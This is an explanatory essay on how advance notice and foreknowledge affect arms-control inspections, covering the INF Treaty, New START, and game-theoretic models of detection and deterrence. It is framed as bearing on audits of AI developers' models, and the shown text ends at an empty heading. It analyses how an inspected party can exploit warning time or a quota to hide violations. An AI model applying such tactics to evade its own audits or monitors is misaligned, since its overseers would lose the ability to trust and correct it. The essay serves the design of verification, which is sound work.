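# Notice periods and foreknowledge of inspections in arms control, and what they imply for AI audits

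## Why advance notice matters to an inspection

In an on-site inspection, officials from another state or an international body visit a factory, military base or laboratory to check that the host is keeping an agreement. Most agreements require the inspectors to give notice, which can range from a few hours to weeks. The length matters because a host that is breaking the agreement can use the time to remove, hide or disguise what the inspectors have come to find. Negotiators of treaties on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons have bargained over these periods, sometimes hour by hour. The same issue arises for artificial intelligence, where outside auditors test private developers' models and researchers have proposed that states check each other's training of large AI systems.

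### Why states accept inspections, and why they ask for notice

A state lets foreign inspectors in mainly so that its own inspectors, or an agency it trusts, can get into other states. The alternative is to monitor from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States and Russia gather most of their information about each other's forces through "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other remote sensors. That worked tolerably well for missile silos, bombers and submarines. Fetter and Garwin pointed out in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989) that missiles on trucks are harder to count because they move around and are often out of view, and that the nuclear and conventional versions of a cruise missile look nearly the same. Monitoring these weapons therefore requires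 inspectors on site.

Inspectors do not need to catch every breach. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has in the past judged a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, have a similar aim. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) quotes the agency's model agreement, which refers to deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". An inspection does little to deter a host that expects detection to come too late or not at all.

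Even a host that is complying with an agreement has reasons to want notice of an inspection. Missile fuel, nerve agent and running reactors are dangerous to people who don't know the site, so staff may have to stop work and brief the inspectors. The host must find escorts, interpreters and transport. It also has secrets that the agreement does not cover. Fetter and Garwin worried that inspection equipment could be used for spying and reveal, for instance, that a missile force was less ready to fire than its enemies thought. They also warned that revealing where every mobile missile was at one moment could raise fears of a pre-emptive strike. Many agreements therefore allow some form of managed access, meaning negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, and the host needs time to cover a control panel or clear a computer screen. Few governments like foreigners arriving uninvited at a military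 base, and notice preserves the form of an invited visit.

From outside, legitimate preparation looks much like sanitization, the removal or disguise of evidence before inspectors see it. Both use the same hours, so inspectors cannot allow time for one without allowing it for the other. Inspectors also press for short notice because, as Fetter and Garwin noted, it lets the inspecting state time the inspection to suit its own intelligence and train its satellites on the site just beforehand to see whether anything leaves.

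### The stages of notice

An inspected state learns about an inspection in stages. Usually it hears first that a team is coming, with a date and a point of entry, the airport or other place where inspectors must enter the country. The inspectors also name the site they will visit, and agreements differ considerably on whether this site designation comes with the announcement, after the team has landed, or only at the gate. Movement restrictions may then require the state to keep accountable items where they are until the team arrives. The inspectors travel to the site, wait for admission and go in. Once inside, they often choose which missile, drum of chemicals or log page to examine or, in some proposals for AI, which part of a training record.

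Each stage gives the host a different kind of knowledge. Knowing that an inspection will happen some time this year is of little use to a cheater, since the treaty already provides for it. Knowing when but not where helps only a host that can clean all its sites for the day, or that has kept the violation at one site and can clean that site whenever an inspection is announced. A host that knows where but not when must keep that site clean all the time, which is close to complying. A host that knows both can stage what the inspectors see. Even then, the inspectors' choice of item may defeat it if the base has fifty missiles and any of them could carry the illegal load.

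The important interval is the warning time, which runs from when the host learns that a particular site or item will be checked to when the inspectors gain access to it. One visit can therefore have two warning times, perhaps a day for a base and half an hour for a missile there. An unannounced inspection, which the host learns of only when the inspectors arrive, has almost no warning time on paper. If the host learns the target three days early through a leak, surveillance or a good guess, this foreknowledge makes the true warning time three days longer than the agreement provides, and the inspectors may not know.

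### Warning time and cleaning time

Whether 24 hours' notice is long or short depends on the cleaning time, which is how long the host needs to remove, destroy or disguise the traces of a violation. Cleaning time depends on the evidence involved.

The crew of a truck-mounted missile can drive it into a forest within the hour, and the main obstacle is a satellite overhead or a ban on movement. A paper file can be destroyed or removed even faster, since someone can burn it or carry it out under a coat. Satellites won't detect this, and movement restrictions, which are effective against trucks, do almost nothing to prevent it.

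Work with uranium leaves particles too small to see on floors, on walls and in ventilation ducts. To remove them, the host may have to strip surfaces, repaint or tear out fittings, which takes weeks or longer, and it still cannot be sure that it has found every particle. Fresh paint also gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. A fixed production line is harder to remove than a file but easier to disguise than a contaminated wall. The host cannot take out heavy presses, piping and foundations over a weekend, but its staff might drain the line and switch it to a lawful product.

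A notice period that ruins an inspection for documents may be harmless in an inspection for uranium. A host that has rehearsed, with trucks standing by and a list of what to remove, can clean a site faster than inspectors would estimate. Haste can also give the host away. Fetter and Garwin thought inspectors would seldom find an illegal missile, since a cheater would always do better to find excuses for delaying or refusing the visit. The inspecting state would instead see the delay, or a convoy leaving by the back gate. This evidence is ambiguous, and they foresaw the paradox that once a treaty defines clear proof, the world may refuse to accept anything less.

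### A simple model of detection

Some arithmetic shows how much the warning costs. Let q be the chance that a single inspection catches an existing violation. Three things have to go right for the inspectors, so q is a product of three chances:

q = (chance that they choose the right site) × (chance that the evidence survives the warning) × (chance that they recognize it)

Suppose the inspectors pick the guilty site one time in four, the evidence survives four times in five, and they recognize it half the time. Then q = 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. One inspection is a poor bet. But the chance of missing the violation every time in n independent inspections is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of catching it at least once is

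D = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1 and n = 20, D is about 88 per cent. If the host gets more warning, so that the evidence survives half as often, only two times in five, q falls to 0.05 and D to about 64 per cent. The inspectors would then need about 41 visits instead of 20 to bring D back to 88 per cent. If the warning time exceeds the cleaning time by enough that no evidence ever survives, q is zero and no number of visits helps.

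Fetter and Garwin gave an example that uses the same formula. They imagined a treaty that requires a tag on every permitted mobile missile, so any untagged missile is a violation. A cheater hides 100 untagged missiles in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers a random one per cent of the area, and the inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding any given missile there. The inspected patch contains one illegal missile on average, so q is about 0.18, and four inspections a year give an 80 per cent chance of discovery within two years. The example assumes that the missiles do not move. If the crews had enough warning to drive half of them out of the patch before each inspection, q would drop to about 0.095 and the chance of discovery within two years to 55 per cent.

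The formula also assumes that inspections are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the odds for the next. This is reasonable when inspections fail through bad luck in the choice of site, but a standing leak can compromise all of them at once, as the Iraqi case will show.

### When cheating does not pay

Detection matters to the host only in relation to what it stands to win and lose. Let b be the gain from cheating that stays undetected and c the loss if the cheater is caught, both measured against honest compliance. A host that cheats gains b with probability 1 − D and loses c with probability D, so on average cheating brings it

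(1 − D)b − Dc

The expected payoff from cheating is negative when the probability of detection, D, is greater than b/(b + c), where b is the gain from cheating undetected and c is the loss from being caught. If the gain and loss are equal, the inspectors need a better than even chance of detecting the cheating. If the loss is nine times the gain, they need a chance of just over 10 per cent. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties, using d for the gain and b for the penalty.

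Under this condition, inspections with the earlier 88 per cent detection rate deter any host whose gain is less than about seven times its loss. At 64 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 1.8 times the loss. Halving the survival chance therefore takes 24 points off the detection rate but cuts the largest gain-to-loss ratio that inspections can deter by about three-quarters. Deterrence depends on the host's estimate of D. Where foreknowledge is secret, the inspectors still believe the rate is 88 per cent and are reassured by each clean visit, while the host acts on the lower figure.

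Avenhaus gives an example from the Munich transport system. To make dodging the fare no cheaper on average than paying it, inspectors need to check a share of trips equal to the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied that rule. Fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they brought in only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare-dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could start work, so the checks did not surprise them.

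### Inspection games and the assumption of a hidden draw

The deterrence condition treats the inspectors' behaviour as given. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices, lets both sides plan. Researchers began applying it to inspections during the test-ban and disarmament talks of the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND research institute, models an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed period or series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew from this early work.

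*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's game, in which the inspected party, or host, knows how many inspections have taken place but must decide in each period whether to cheat at the same moment as the inspector decides whether to come. Suppose there are two months and one inspection, and the host gains one unit if it cheats successfully and loses one if it is caught. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first month with probability one third. If the host cheats in the first month, it succeeds two times in three and gets caught one time in three, for an average gain of a third of a unit. If it waits, one time in three the inspector will have used up the visit and the host can cheat safely in the second month; otherwise it behaves. That also averages a third of a unit, so the host cannot do better. But if the host learns in advance which month the inspector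 has drawn, it can cheat in the other month every time and gain a full unit, three times what it could expect without notice.

Much of this literature nevertheless recommends openness. Under "inspector leadership", the inspector announces the probability of a visit and binds itself to it, using what von Stengel calls a roulette wheel that both sides can trust. In his model, where a caught violation is bad for both parties, the host then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus similarly finds that, when inspections sometimes raise false alarms, fully legal behaviour is not a stable outcome of the ordinary game but becomes one if the inspector credibly announces its procedure beforehand. This is consistent with the example of the Munich fare-dodgers, because publishing the odds deters violations as long as the result of the draw stays secret. A quota, however, can reveal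 when inspections have ended. In von Stengel's leadership game, the host starts cheating as soon as the last permitted inspection is over, because it knows that no more will come.

The value of secrecy depends on the setting. Avenhaus compares two versions of a nuclear plant that undergoes a thorough check at the end of each year and one lighter check in between. The operator's gain grows steadily until a diversion is detected. In the first version, the operator sees the interim check happen and can start diverting material right after it. In the second, it must settle its plan without that knowledge. If the checks are flawless and raise no false alarms, his formulas imply that the penalty must exceed half of a full year's gain to deter the operator in the first version, but only about 37 per cent of that gain in the second. The effect is limited because the year-end check still catches every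 diversion.

In these models, the host chooses without knowing the inspector's draw, and foreknowledge breaks that assumption. It also undermines a premise that Dresher himself flagged, that the things the inspector samples from are unchanged, since the host may tamper with them to make detection less likely. The models also generally assume that the inspector gets in once it decides to go, whereas Fetter and Garwin expected a cheater about to be caught to delay the inspector's entry.

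In *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), Xu, Jiang and colleagues calculate the effect of a partial leak. In one example, a guard can protect two of four targets at a time, and the attacker knows the guard's probabilities. With no leak, the best random schedule gives the guard an average score of 0, on a scale from −2 to 2. If the guard always protects the same targets in pairs, an attacker who also learns whether the first target is currently protected can work out the rest of the schedule, and the score falls to −4/3. A schedule redesigned for the leak, which mixes the pairs differently, raises the score to −1/3. The guard recovers three-quarters of the loss, but only because the guard knows which target the leak is about.

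## The INF Treaty: naming the site only after inspectors had landed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, had a two-part notice system that was designed to give the host time to prepare while hiding the inspectors' choice of site. The host learned that a team was coming at least 16 hours before the plane landed, but learned which site the team wanted to inspect only some hours after the landing.

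The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried, and gave both sides three years from June 1988 to destroy the ones they had. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 2,692 missiles destroyed, 1,846 of them Soviet. The Soviet SS-20, the missile that most worried Western Europe, travelled by truck and could operate away from its base, so satellites could not reliably count them.

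Neither side had much practice at inspecting the other. Harahan writes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, that Washington had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years with little success. One of the few precedents, the Stockholm Document of 1986, let four-person teams watch large military exercises. An exercise with 17,000 soldiers is much harder to hide than a missile on a truck, and the document's 35 participating states carried out only five such inspections in 1987.

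### The procedure hour by hour

The hours come from the treaty's Inspection Protocol, which the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces. The inspecting side sent its notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, message centres in Washington and Moscow. The notice gave the point of entry, the expected time of arrival, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and when the team would name its site. It did not include the site or the type of inspection.

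The team leader named the site between four and 24 hours after the team was due to land. Within one hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to stop any missile, missile stage, launcher or support equipment covered by the treaty from leaving it until the inspectors arrived. The host had to get the team there within nine hours of that same set time. At the site, the inspectors received a briefing of at most an hour and then had up to 24 hours to inspect, or up to eight more if their escort agreed.

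The table shows the timeline of one inspection under these limits, in hours from landing, if the inspectors give the shortest notice allowed and the host uses all the time it has.

| Step | Site named as early as possible | Site named as late as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Host receives notice of arrival | 16 hours before landing | 16 hours before landing |
| Team lands | 0 | 0 |
| Team leader names the site | 4 | 24 |
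| Host stops movements out of the site | 5 | 25 |
| Team reaches the site | 13 | 33 |
| Briefing ends and inspection starts | 14 | 34 |
| Inspection ends | 38 | 58 |
| Both sides finish the report | 42 | 62 |

The host therefore knew for 29 to 49 hours that a team was coming to one of its sites, but it knew which site for only nine hours, or ten counting the briefing. It could lawfully move missiles out of that site only during the first of those hours.

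Inspectors withheld the site's name only when surprise was useful. When they went to watch the host destroy missiles, they gave 72 hours' notice that named the site, since the host had scheduled the event itself.

### What the freeze could and could not stop

Movement restrictions suited these inspections because everything the inspectors were looking for was large. The protocol let them enter only rooms, and open only containers, that were big enough to hold a treaty item. To remove an SS-20, a host needed a truck, a road and a gate, and the treaty forbade it to use them for most of the warning time. Later missile treaties kept the movement restrictions, and New START also let inspectors choose which missile to inspect once they were at the base.

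During the nine hours, however, the inspectors were at the airport or on a plane with their escorts, so the inspecting side had to rely on satellites to check whether the host was obeying the freeze. The treaty prohibited both sides from interfering with each other's satellites or using concealment to defeat them, and the inspecting side could arrange to have the site photographed because it had chosen it in advance. A picture of a launcher leaving during the freeze would have shown a violation, whatever the inspectors later found.

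To exploit the hour before the freeze, the host would have needed crews standing by at every base where it kept illegal missiles. A crew that is ready to go can be in the forest within an hour, but no one at the base could act until the site's name had been relayed from the airport. A second, smaller gap opened when the team arrived. The freeze ended then, but the inspectors' right to guard the exits and search vehicles applied only during the inspection, which began after the briefing. To use that gap, a crew would have had to drive a missile off the base with up to ten inspectors already there.

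The period before site designation mattered more. For at least 20 hours, the host knew that inspectors were coming and could move missiles freely, although it did not know which base they would inspect. This mainly helped a host that kept all its illegal missiles at one base, because clearing away a missile on a truck takes far less than 20 hours. But that host would have had to empty the base up to 20 times a year under satellite observation. It could avoid this by keeping the missiles somewhere the inspectors had no right to go.

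### What the point of entry gave away

The first notice also named the point of entry, which revealed more about the site than the drafters of a two-part procedure would have wanted. Inspectors visiting the Soviet Union or the United States had to land at the point of entry nearest to the site, and each allied country that hosted missiles had its own point of entry. The notice therefore narrowed the list of possible sites at least 20 hours before the team leader named one.

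How much the notice narrowed the list of possible sites depended on the airport. A team landing in Moscow could be heading for any of 72 sites in the western Soviet Union, by Harahan's count. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the American agency's first director, gives 33 sites for Ulan-Ude, the point of entry in eastern Siberia. East Germany had six Soviet missile bases, according to Richter, and Czechoslovakia had only one, so telling the Soviets that a team would land in Prague practically told them which base it would inspect.

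The western side had the same problem, because a landing point could reveal the site in countries that had only one. Richter counts six sites in West Germany, two each in Britain and Belgium, and one each in Italy and the Netherlands. If a Soviet team announced it would land in Rome, the Americans could infer that it was going to inspect the cruise missile base at Comiso in Sicily. They then had at least 29 hours' warning instead of nine, and they were free to move missiles out for the first 21 of those hours. If the Soviet team leader waited the full 24 hours before naming the site, the figures rose to 49 and 41 hours.

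The inspectors' names may also have given the host a clue about the site. Lajoie wrote that the agency tailored its teams to the target, sending more SS-20 specialists to an SS-20 base than to a storage site for older missiles. The host received the names at least 16 hours before the team landed. Each side's list held no more than 200 inspectors, so the host could feasibly have tracked their specialties and used them to guess what type of site the team planned to inspect.

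### Quotas and second sites

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, for a total of 185. No more than half of a year's inspections could take place in any one allied country. A side could have only one inspection of an active site and one of a former site under way at a time, so once the team leader had named an active base, the host knew that no other active base could be inspected until that inspection ended.

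If the Americans had chosen evenly and at random among the roughly 130 Soviet sites on the list, their 20 visits a year would have given any single site a 14 per cent chance of at least one visit in a year and a 37 per cent chance over the first three years. If a violation had been spread across ten sites, the chance of visiting at least one of them in a year would have been 80 per cent. So the quota, like the two-part notice, worked best against large-scale cheating.

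A host can also learn from a yearly quota when it is safe from inspection, as in von Stengel's model. If one side had used up its 20 visits by October, the other would have faced no more of them until January. The obvious remedy was to hold one visit back until late December.

Some teams could go on to a second site without leaving the country, and the host then lost its 16 hours' notice. Teams could do this in the first round of inspections in 1988, which checked each side's opening declaration, and on visits to confirm that a base had closed or to watch or confirm the destruction of missiles. The team could return to the point of entry and name the next site there, and the one-hour freeze and the nine-hour limit applied again. Or it could name the next site as soon as it had finished the paperwork at the first. The host then had to deliver the team "without unjustified delay", but the protocol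 did not apply the freeze or the nine-hour limit.

Teams on short-notice inspections did not have this right. They had to return to the point of entry and fly home within 24 hours, and the next visit began with a fresh notice. The host therefore always got both stages of warning before the inspections that depended most on surprise.

The longest journeys combined the other types of inspection. In the autumn of 1988, Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan's team watched the Soviets destroy missiles at Saryozek in Kazakhstan and then at Kansk in Siberia, before confirming that a base near the Pacific coast had closed. The whole trip covered 37,000 kilometres in five weeks. The inspection of the last base was hardly a surprise, since its commander had told a Soviet newspaper in July that the Americans would not find the missiles there because he had already sent them away to be destroyed.

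### How the inspections went

The American agency was founded less than six months before its first inspection. Lajoie ordered practice inspections at all 31 American sites, beginning in April 1988, although two of his colonels wanted to postpone them. The mock inspectors spoke Russian and usually went over each site twice. The Soviets held similar rehearsals. The exercises trained the inspectors, but they also showed the staff at each base what foreign visitors would be able to see, which is useful to a host whether or not it is honest.

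The nine-hour limit was hard for the host to meet. American planners found that commercial flights in Europe were too slow and that leasing aircraft would cost more than $50 million a year, so the Air Force took on the job. On the Soviet side, Troyan's last trip included a 2,120-kilometre flight from Ulan-Ude to Vladivostok and then a bus ride through forest. An honest host needed most of the nine hours for travel. Iraq later took advantage of the time that inspectors spent waiting.

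The first American team landed in Moscow on the morning of 1 July 1988. Its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, waited the minimum four hours before naming an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The Soviets took the team there by plane and bus. After a briefing, the inspection began at 4:01 the next morning and lasted about eight hours. Soviet teams seem to have been in less of a hurry. Lajoie wrote that the Americans took them to their chosen site within about 30 hours of arrival, which is close to the slower column of the table.

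In the first two months, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. By the middle of 1991, each side had also used all 60 of its short-notice inspections. Harahan found that none of these inspections had needed the optional eight extra hours. He records a lot of waiting in airports, and five American flights in the first two months that could not leave as planned. The United States still met every deadline for delivering Soviet inspectors.

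Under the protocol, inspectors who saw something they could not explain asked the escort about it. If the answer did not satisfy them, the escort photographed the object with the inspectors' Polaroid camera, and the picture went into the report. Judging compliance was left to the inspectors' governments, which could take a dispute to a joint commission in Geneva. One early disagreement concerned the SS-20 missile. According to Lajoie, the Soviets said at first that it was too unstable to leave its canister, the sealed tube in which it travelled, and so the Americans could not examine it. The Soviets eventually took one out, separated its two stages and let the Americans measure and weigh them.

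The SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, posed a harder problem. It looked much like the SS-20, travelled in a similar canister and was moving into some of the old SS-20 bases. American negotiators feared that the Soviets might hide an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister, where no freeze or search of the base would reveal it. Inspectors were therefore allowed to measure the neutrons coming through the canister wall, which would differ because an SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one. If the reading differed by more than 50 per cent from the reference for an SS-25, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the reading. The host learned which one only after the team had reached the base, so it had far less warning for the individual missile than the nine hours it had for the site.

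The treaty required no notice for inspections at the Votkinsk plant in the Urals, which had assembled SS-20s and now assembled SS-25s. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gate and checked every vehicle leaving the plant that was large enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also look inside a canister. Lajoie conceded that Votkinsk, the only place in the Soviet Union where American inspectors were permanently based, was not the most likely place for cheating.

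The treaty set out a separate procedure for observing bases with longer-range mobile missiles by satellite, which inspectors could not visit unless they were converted INF bases. Six times a year, each side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at one such base and display the missiles. The host had to comply within six hours and leave everything in the open until 12 hours after the request. This right lasted at most three years.

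Richter concludes that the first round of inspections generally confirmed what the two sides had declared, a considerable achievement given how little they trusted each other. But the inspectors checked only the sites on the host's list, so they could not establish whether it had missiles elsewhere. Lajoie told an American audience that the treaty was not "an anyplace, anytime" regime and that he could inspect only what the two governments had listed.

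### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

In October 1989, the Soviet Union declared that it had destroyed all its SS-23s, truck-mounted missiles with a range of about 500 kilometres. The following March, East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. According to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990), Washington asked Moscow for an explanation after seeing East German news coverage, and Soviet officials then confirmed sending the missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

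The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to its allies, 24 to each country, two years before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had declared 239 SS-23s to the inspectors, so the transferred missiles equalled 30 per cent of the declared stock.

These SS-23s did not necessarily breach the treaty, which prohibited the two parties from possessing such missiles but did not mention missiles that belonged to their allies. The Americans had wanted it that way. When the Soviets tried during the negotiations to include the American-owned warheads for West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, the Americans replied that a treaty between two countries could not cover a third country's systems. West Germany promised separately to give the missiles up. The Soviets could apply the same reasoning to the SS-23s,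 provided that they had actually transferred them to their allies. But both sides knew about the Pershings when they signed the treaty, whereas the Americans learned of the SS-23s more than two years later.

The American congressman Henry Hyde saw the affair as a failure of verification. Hyde (1990) argued in *The SS-23 Issue* that the late discovery illustrated problems that would also trouble future arms control, and that it made dealings with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, more uneasy.

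Shorter notice would not have helped inspectors find the SS-23s in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases in both countries in the summer of 1988, when the SS-23s were already there. But those missiles belonged to the local armies, and the treaty listed only Soviet bases. In the earlier formula, the inspectors' chance of choosing the right site was zero, which made the chance of detection zero however many visits they made. The missiles came to light because the communist governments that had kept quiet about them fell from power. Bulgaria and Slovakia were still resisting American requests to destroy theirs in 1997, and Richter dates the destruction of the last of these missiles to 2002, without any INF inspectors to verify it.

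### After the inspections ended

The ban on missiles had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, on 31 May 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the dispute that followed. In its compliance reports for 2014 to 2018, the State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile.

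The timing fits von Stengel's model, in which cheating starts when inspections end, but it does not prove that the end of inspections was the cause, since Russia may have wanted the missile for military reasons anyway. Further inspections also might not have found it. The list of sites dated from the 1980s and covered places that had held the old missiles. Short-notice visits might have kept a new missile out of those places, but Russia could have developed and based it elsewhere. To search other sites, American inspectors would have needed a right to visit them on suspicion, which the treaty had never granted.

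## New START: choosing the missile at the base

Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile, which are not visible from outside. Once the inspectors named a base, the host had up to 24 hours to bring them there, compared with nine hours under the INF Treaty. The extra time did less harm than it might have, because the team leader chose which missile to open only after the base had stated how many warheads each of its missiles carried.

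The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lists three limits that both sides had to meet by February 2018: 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty replaced START I, a 1991 agreement that expired in December 2009, and kept its basic verification methods, which were a shared database, notices about changes, satellites and on-site inspections.

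New START's big change was in how the two sides counted warheads. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number, even if an individual missile carried fewer. New START counted the actual reentry vehicles on each missile (the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere). A missile that can carry several may lawfully carry one, and its silo looks the same either way. It was therefore easy to declare a false count, and nobody could check the count without opening the missile.

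### The hours for each type of inspection

START I kept the INF Treaty's timetable for warhead counts, including the 16 hours' notice, according to the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The host had 24 hours instead of nine to bring inspectors to a base for truck-mounted missiles when they were checking the data on it, but it also had to recall its launchers from the field in that time.

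New START doubled the notice, narrowed the period for naming the site and allowed 24 hours for every journey. The official American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that the longer travel limit allowed for safe travel and reduced the number of teams that arrived late because of weather or transport problems.

Type One inspections covered bases with missiles, submarines or bombers in service. Type Two inspections covered places that stored, repaired, tested or dismantled weapons, and sites no longer on the list.

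| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 10 | 8 |
| Notice of arrival | At least 32 hours before landing | At least 32 hours before landing |
| Team leader names the site | Within 4 hours of landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Movement restrictions begin | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming the site | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming the site |
| Team reaches the site | Within 24 hours of that time | Within 24 hours of that time |
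| Briefing | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour |
| Time to inspect | No limit for the warhead count, then up to 24 hours for the rest; 30 hours at an air base | 24 hours, or 12 to confirm most conversions and eliminations |

If the inspectors gave the shortest notice and everyone else took the longest time allowed, the host knew a team was coming 36 hours before it learned which base the team would inspect. It learned which missile 25 hours after that, and could lawfully move missiles out of the base only during the first of those 25 hours.

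The freeze at a Type One site covered more than the INF Treaty's had. The host had to keep missiles on the base and could not open silo doors or submarine hatches, or start fitting or removing reentry vehicles. At Type Two sites, which mostly held missiles without warheads, the freeze mainly stopped missiles, stages, mobile launchers and large containers from leaving. Both freezes lasted through the briefing, which closed a gap the INF Treaty had left. After the briefing, nothing big enough to hold a missile could leave until the inspectors had checked or released it.

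A New START team could also go straight from one site to another, unlike INF teams on short-notice inspections. The team leader named the next site by the time the paperwork at the first was complete, so the second site did not get the 32 hours' notice.

Another rule dealt with a host that emptied a base before the inspectors came. Once the leader had named a Type One site, the escort had to say how many of the site's weapons were there. If the figure was below half of a land base's missiles, 30 per cent of a submarine base's or 70 per cent of an air base's bombers, the leader could choose another site served by the same airport or go home without using up one of the year's inspections. The rule did not stop a host from keeping a few overloaded truck-mounted missiles out on patrol.

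### A warhead count, step by step

When the team arrived at a base with missiles in silos, the escort handed over a written statement of the total number of warheads on the base's missiles and the number on each one. After the briefing, the team leader named in writing the missile to inspect. If the base had declared any launchers empty, the leader could also choose one of those. The freeze then ended for the other missiles but continued for the chosen one until the inspectors reached it.

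The time allowed for the drive from the briefing to the silo depended on the distance, which could be long. On arrival, the inspectors used a satellite receiver to compare the silo's coordinates with the declared ones, which prevented the host from taking them to a different missile. They watched from no more than 50 metres away, unless both sides agreed on a more distant spot with a clear view. From the moment the door opened, they could keep the rim of the silo in sight and check that no vehicle coming near it contained a reentry vehicle.

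The host chose where to show the front section, the part of the missile that holds the warheads. If the host took the section to another building, the inspectors could follow the truck, check the room for spare reentry vehicles, and watch or seal the doors.

The host could then prepare the front section out of the inspectors' sight and cover each reentry vehicle. The inspectors saw the covers beforehand and could measure the rigid ones. The covers hid the weapon's design, but the treaty forbade using them to obscure the number of reentry vehicles. This was a narrow form of managed access, since the inspectors needed only that number.

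Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section from no more than five metres away. If the host said that any objects inside were non-nuclear, such as decoys, the host had to convince the inspectors of this and could use a radiation detector to do so. Afterwards the inspectors could look around the room and under the missile's nose cover for reentry vehicles the crew might have set aside.

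The inspectors then compared their count with the number on the escort's list. The result went into a report that the team leader and an escort signed, and the inspectors could add a note about anything still unclear.

The procedure was much the same at submarine bases, where it covered one missile in one launch tube. At air bases, the leader could choose up to three bombers. But the treaty counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead regardless of what it carried, and neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers.

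### Why the declaration comes first

Suppose a base has 50 missiles and has understated the number of warheads on five of them. With a day's warning, its crews could remove the extra warheads, but they would have to open five silos during a movement freeze, possibly in view of a satellite. The base could instead put the true numbers on the list it gives the inspectors, but then its total would exceed the figure in the database. The host might explain that it had lawfully added warheads since the last update. But if it did this at every base the inspectors visited, it would have to claim matching cuts elsewhere to stay within the limit of 1,550, and later visits could test those claims.

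The host's remaining option is to hand over the false list and hope the inspectors don't choose a missile that exposes it. Because the inspectors chose at the base, the host had to correct all five missiles to be safe, whereas it would have needed to correct only one if they had named their choice at the airport. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same order of events when they use mailbox declarations, which a plant operator submits before learning whether anyone will check them.

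If the base has falsely declared m of its N missiles and the inspectors pick one at random, the chance that they catch a false entry is m/N. Here it is 5/50, or 10 per cent. If the crews secretly corrected two missiles before the team arrived, the chance would drop to 3/50, or 6 per cent, and it would reach zero only when they had corrected all five. With m/N as q, the earlier detection formula gives the chance of catching at least one false entry in n such visits:

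1 − (1 − m/N)^n

The table applies this to an imaginary force of 400 missiles, and every falsely declared missile carries two extra warheads. It assumes that the inspectors use all ten Type One inspections each year to count warheads on missiles.

| Falsely declared missiles | Extra warheads | Chance per count | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
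| 40 | 80 | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 100 | 200 | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Ten inspections a year would probably miss a host that exceeded the warhead limit by 1 per cent, probably catch one that exceeded it by 5 per cent, and almost certainly catch one that exceeded it by 13 per cent. This suits a treaty meant to detect militarily significant violations, since 16 warheads above a limit of 1,550 hardly matter. The real odds of detection were somewhat lower, because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases.

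Putting all the false entries at one base would not have helped this host. In a year, the treaty let inspectors visit at most two bases twice and the others only once. If the 400 missiles stood at eight bases of 50, a side that used all ten inspections on them would have had to visit every base at least once. If 40 of the 50 entries at one base were false, a single count there would have had an 80 per cent chance of catching one.

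A mismatch would also have been clearer evidence than the delays and excuses that Fetter and Garwin expected from cheaters. A host would find it harder to explain three warheads on a missile that the base had listed with one, although it might still call a single mismatch a clerical error.

### Identifiers, notices and satellites

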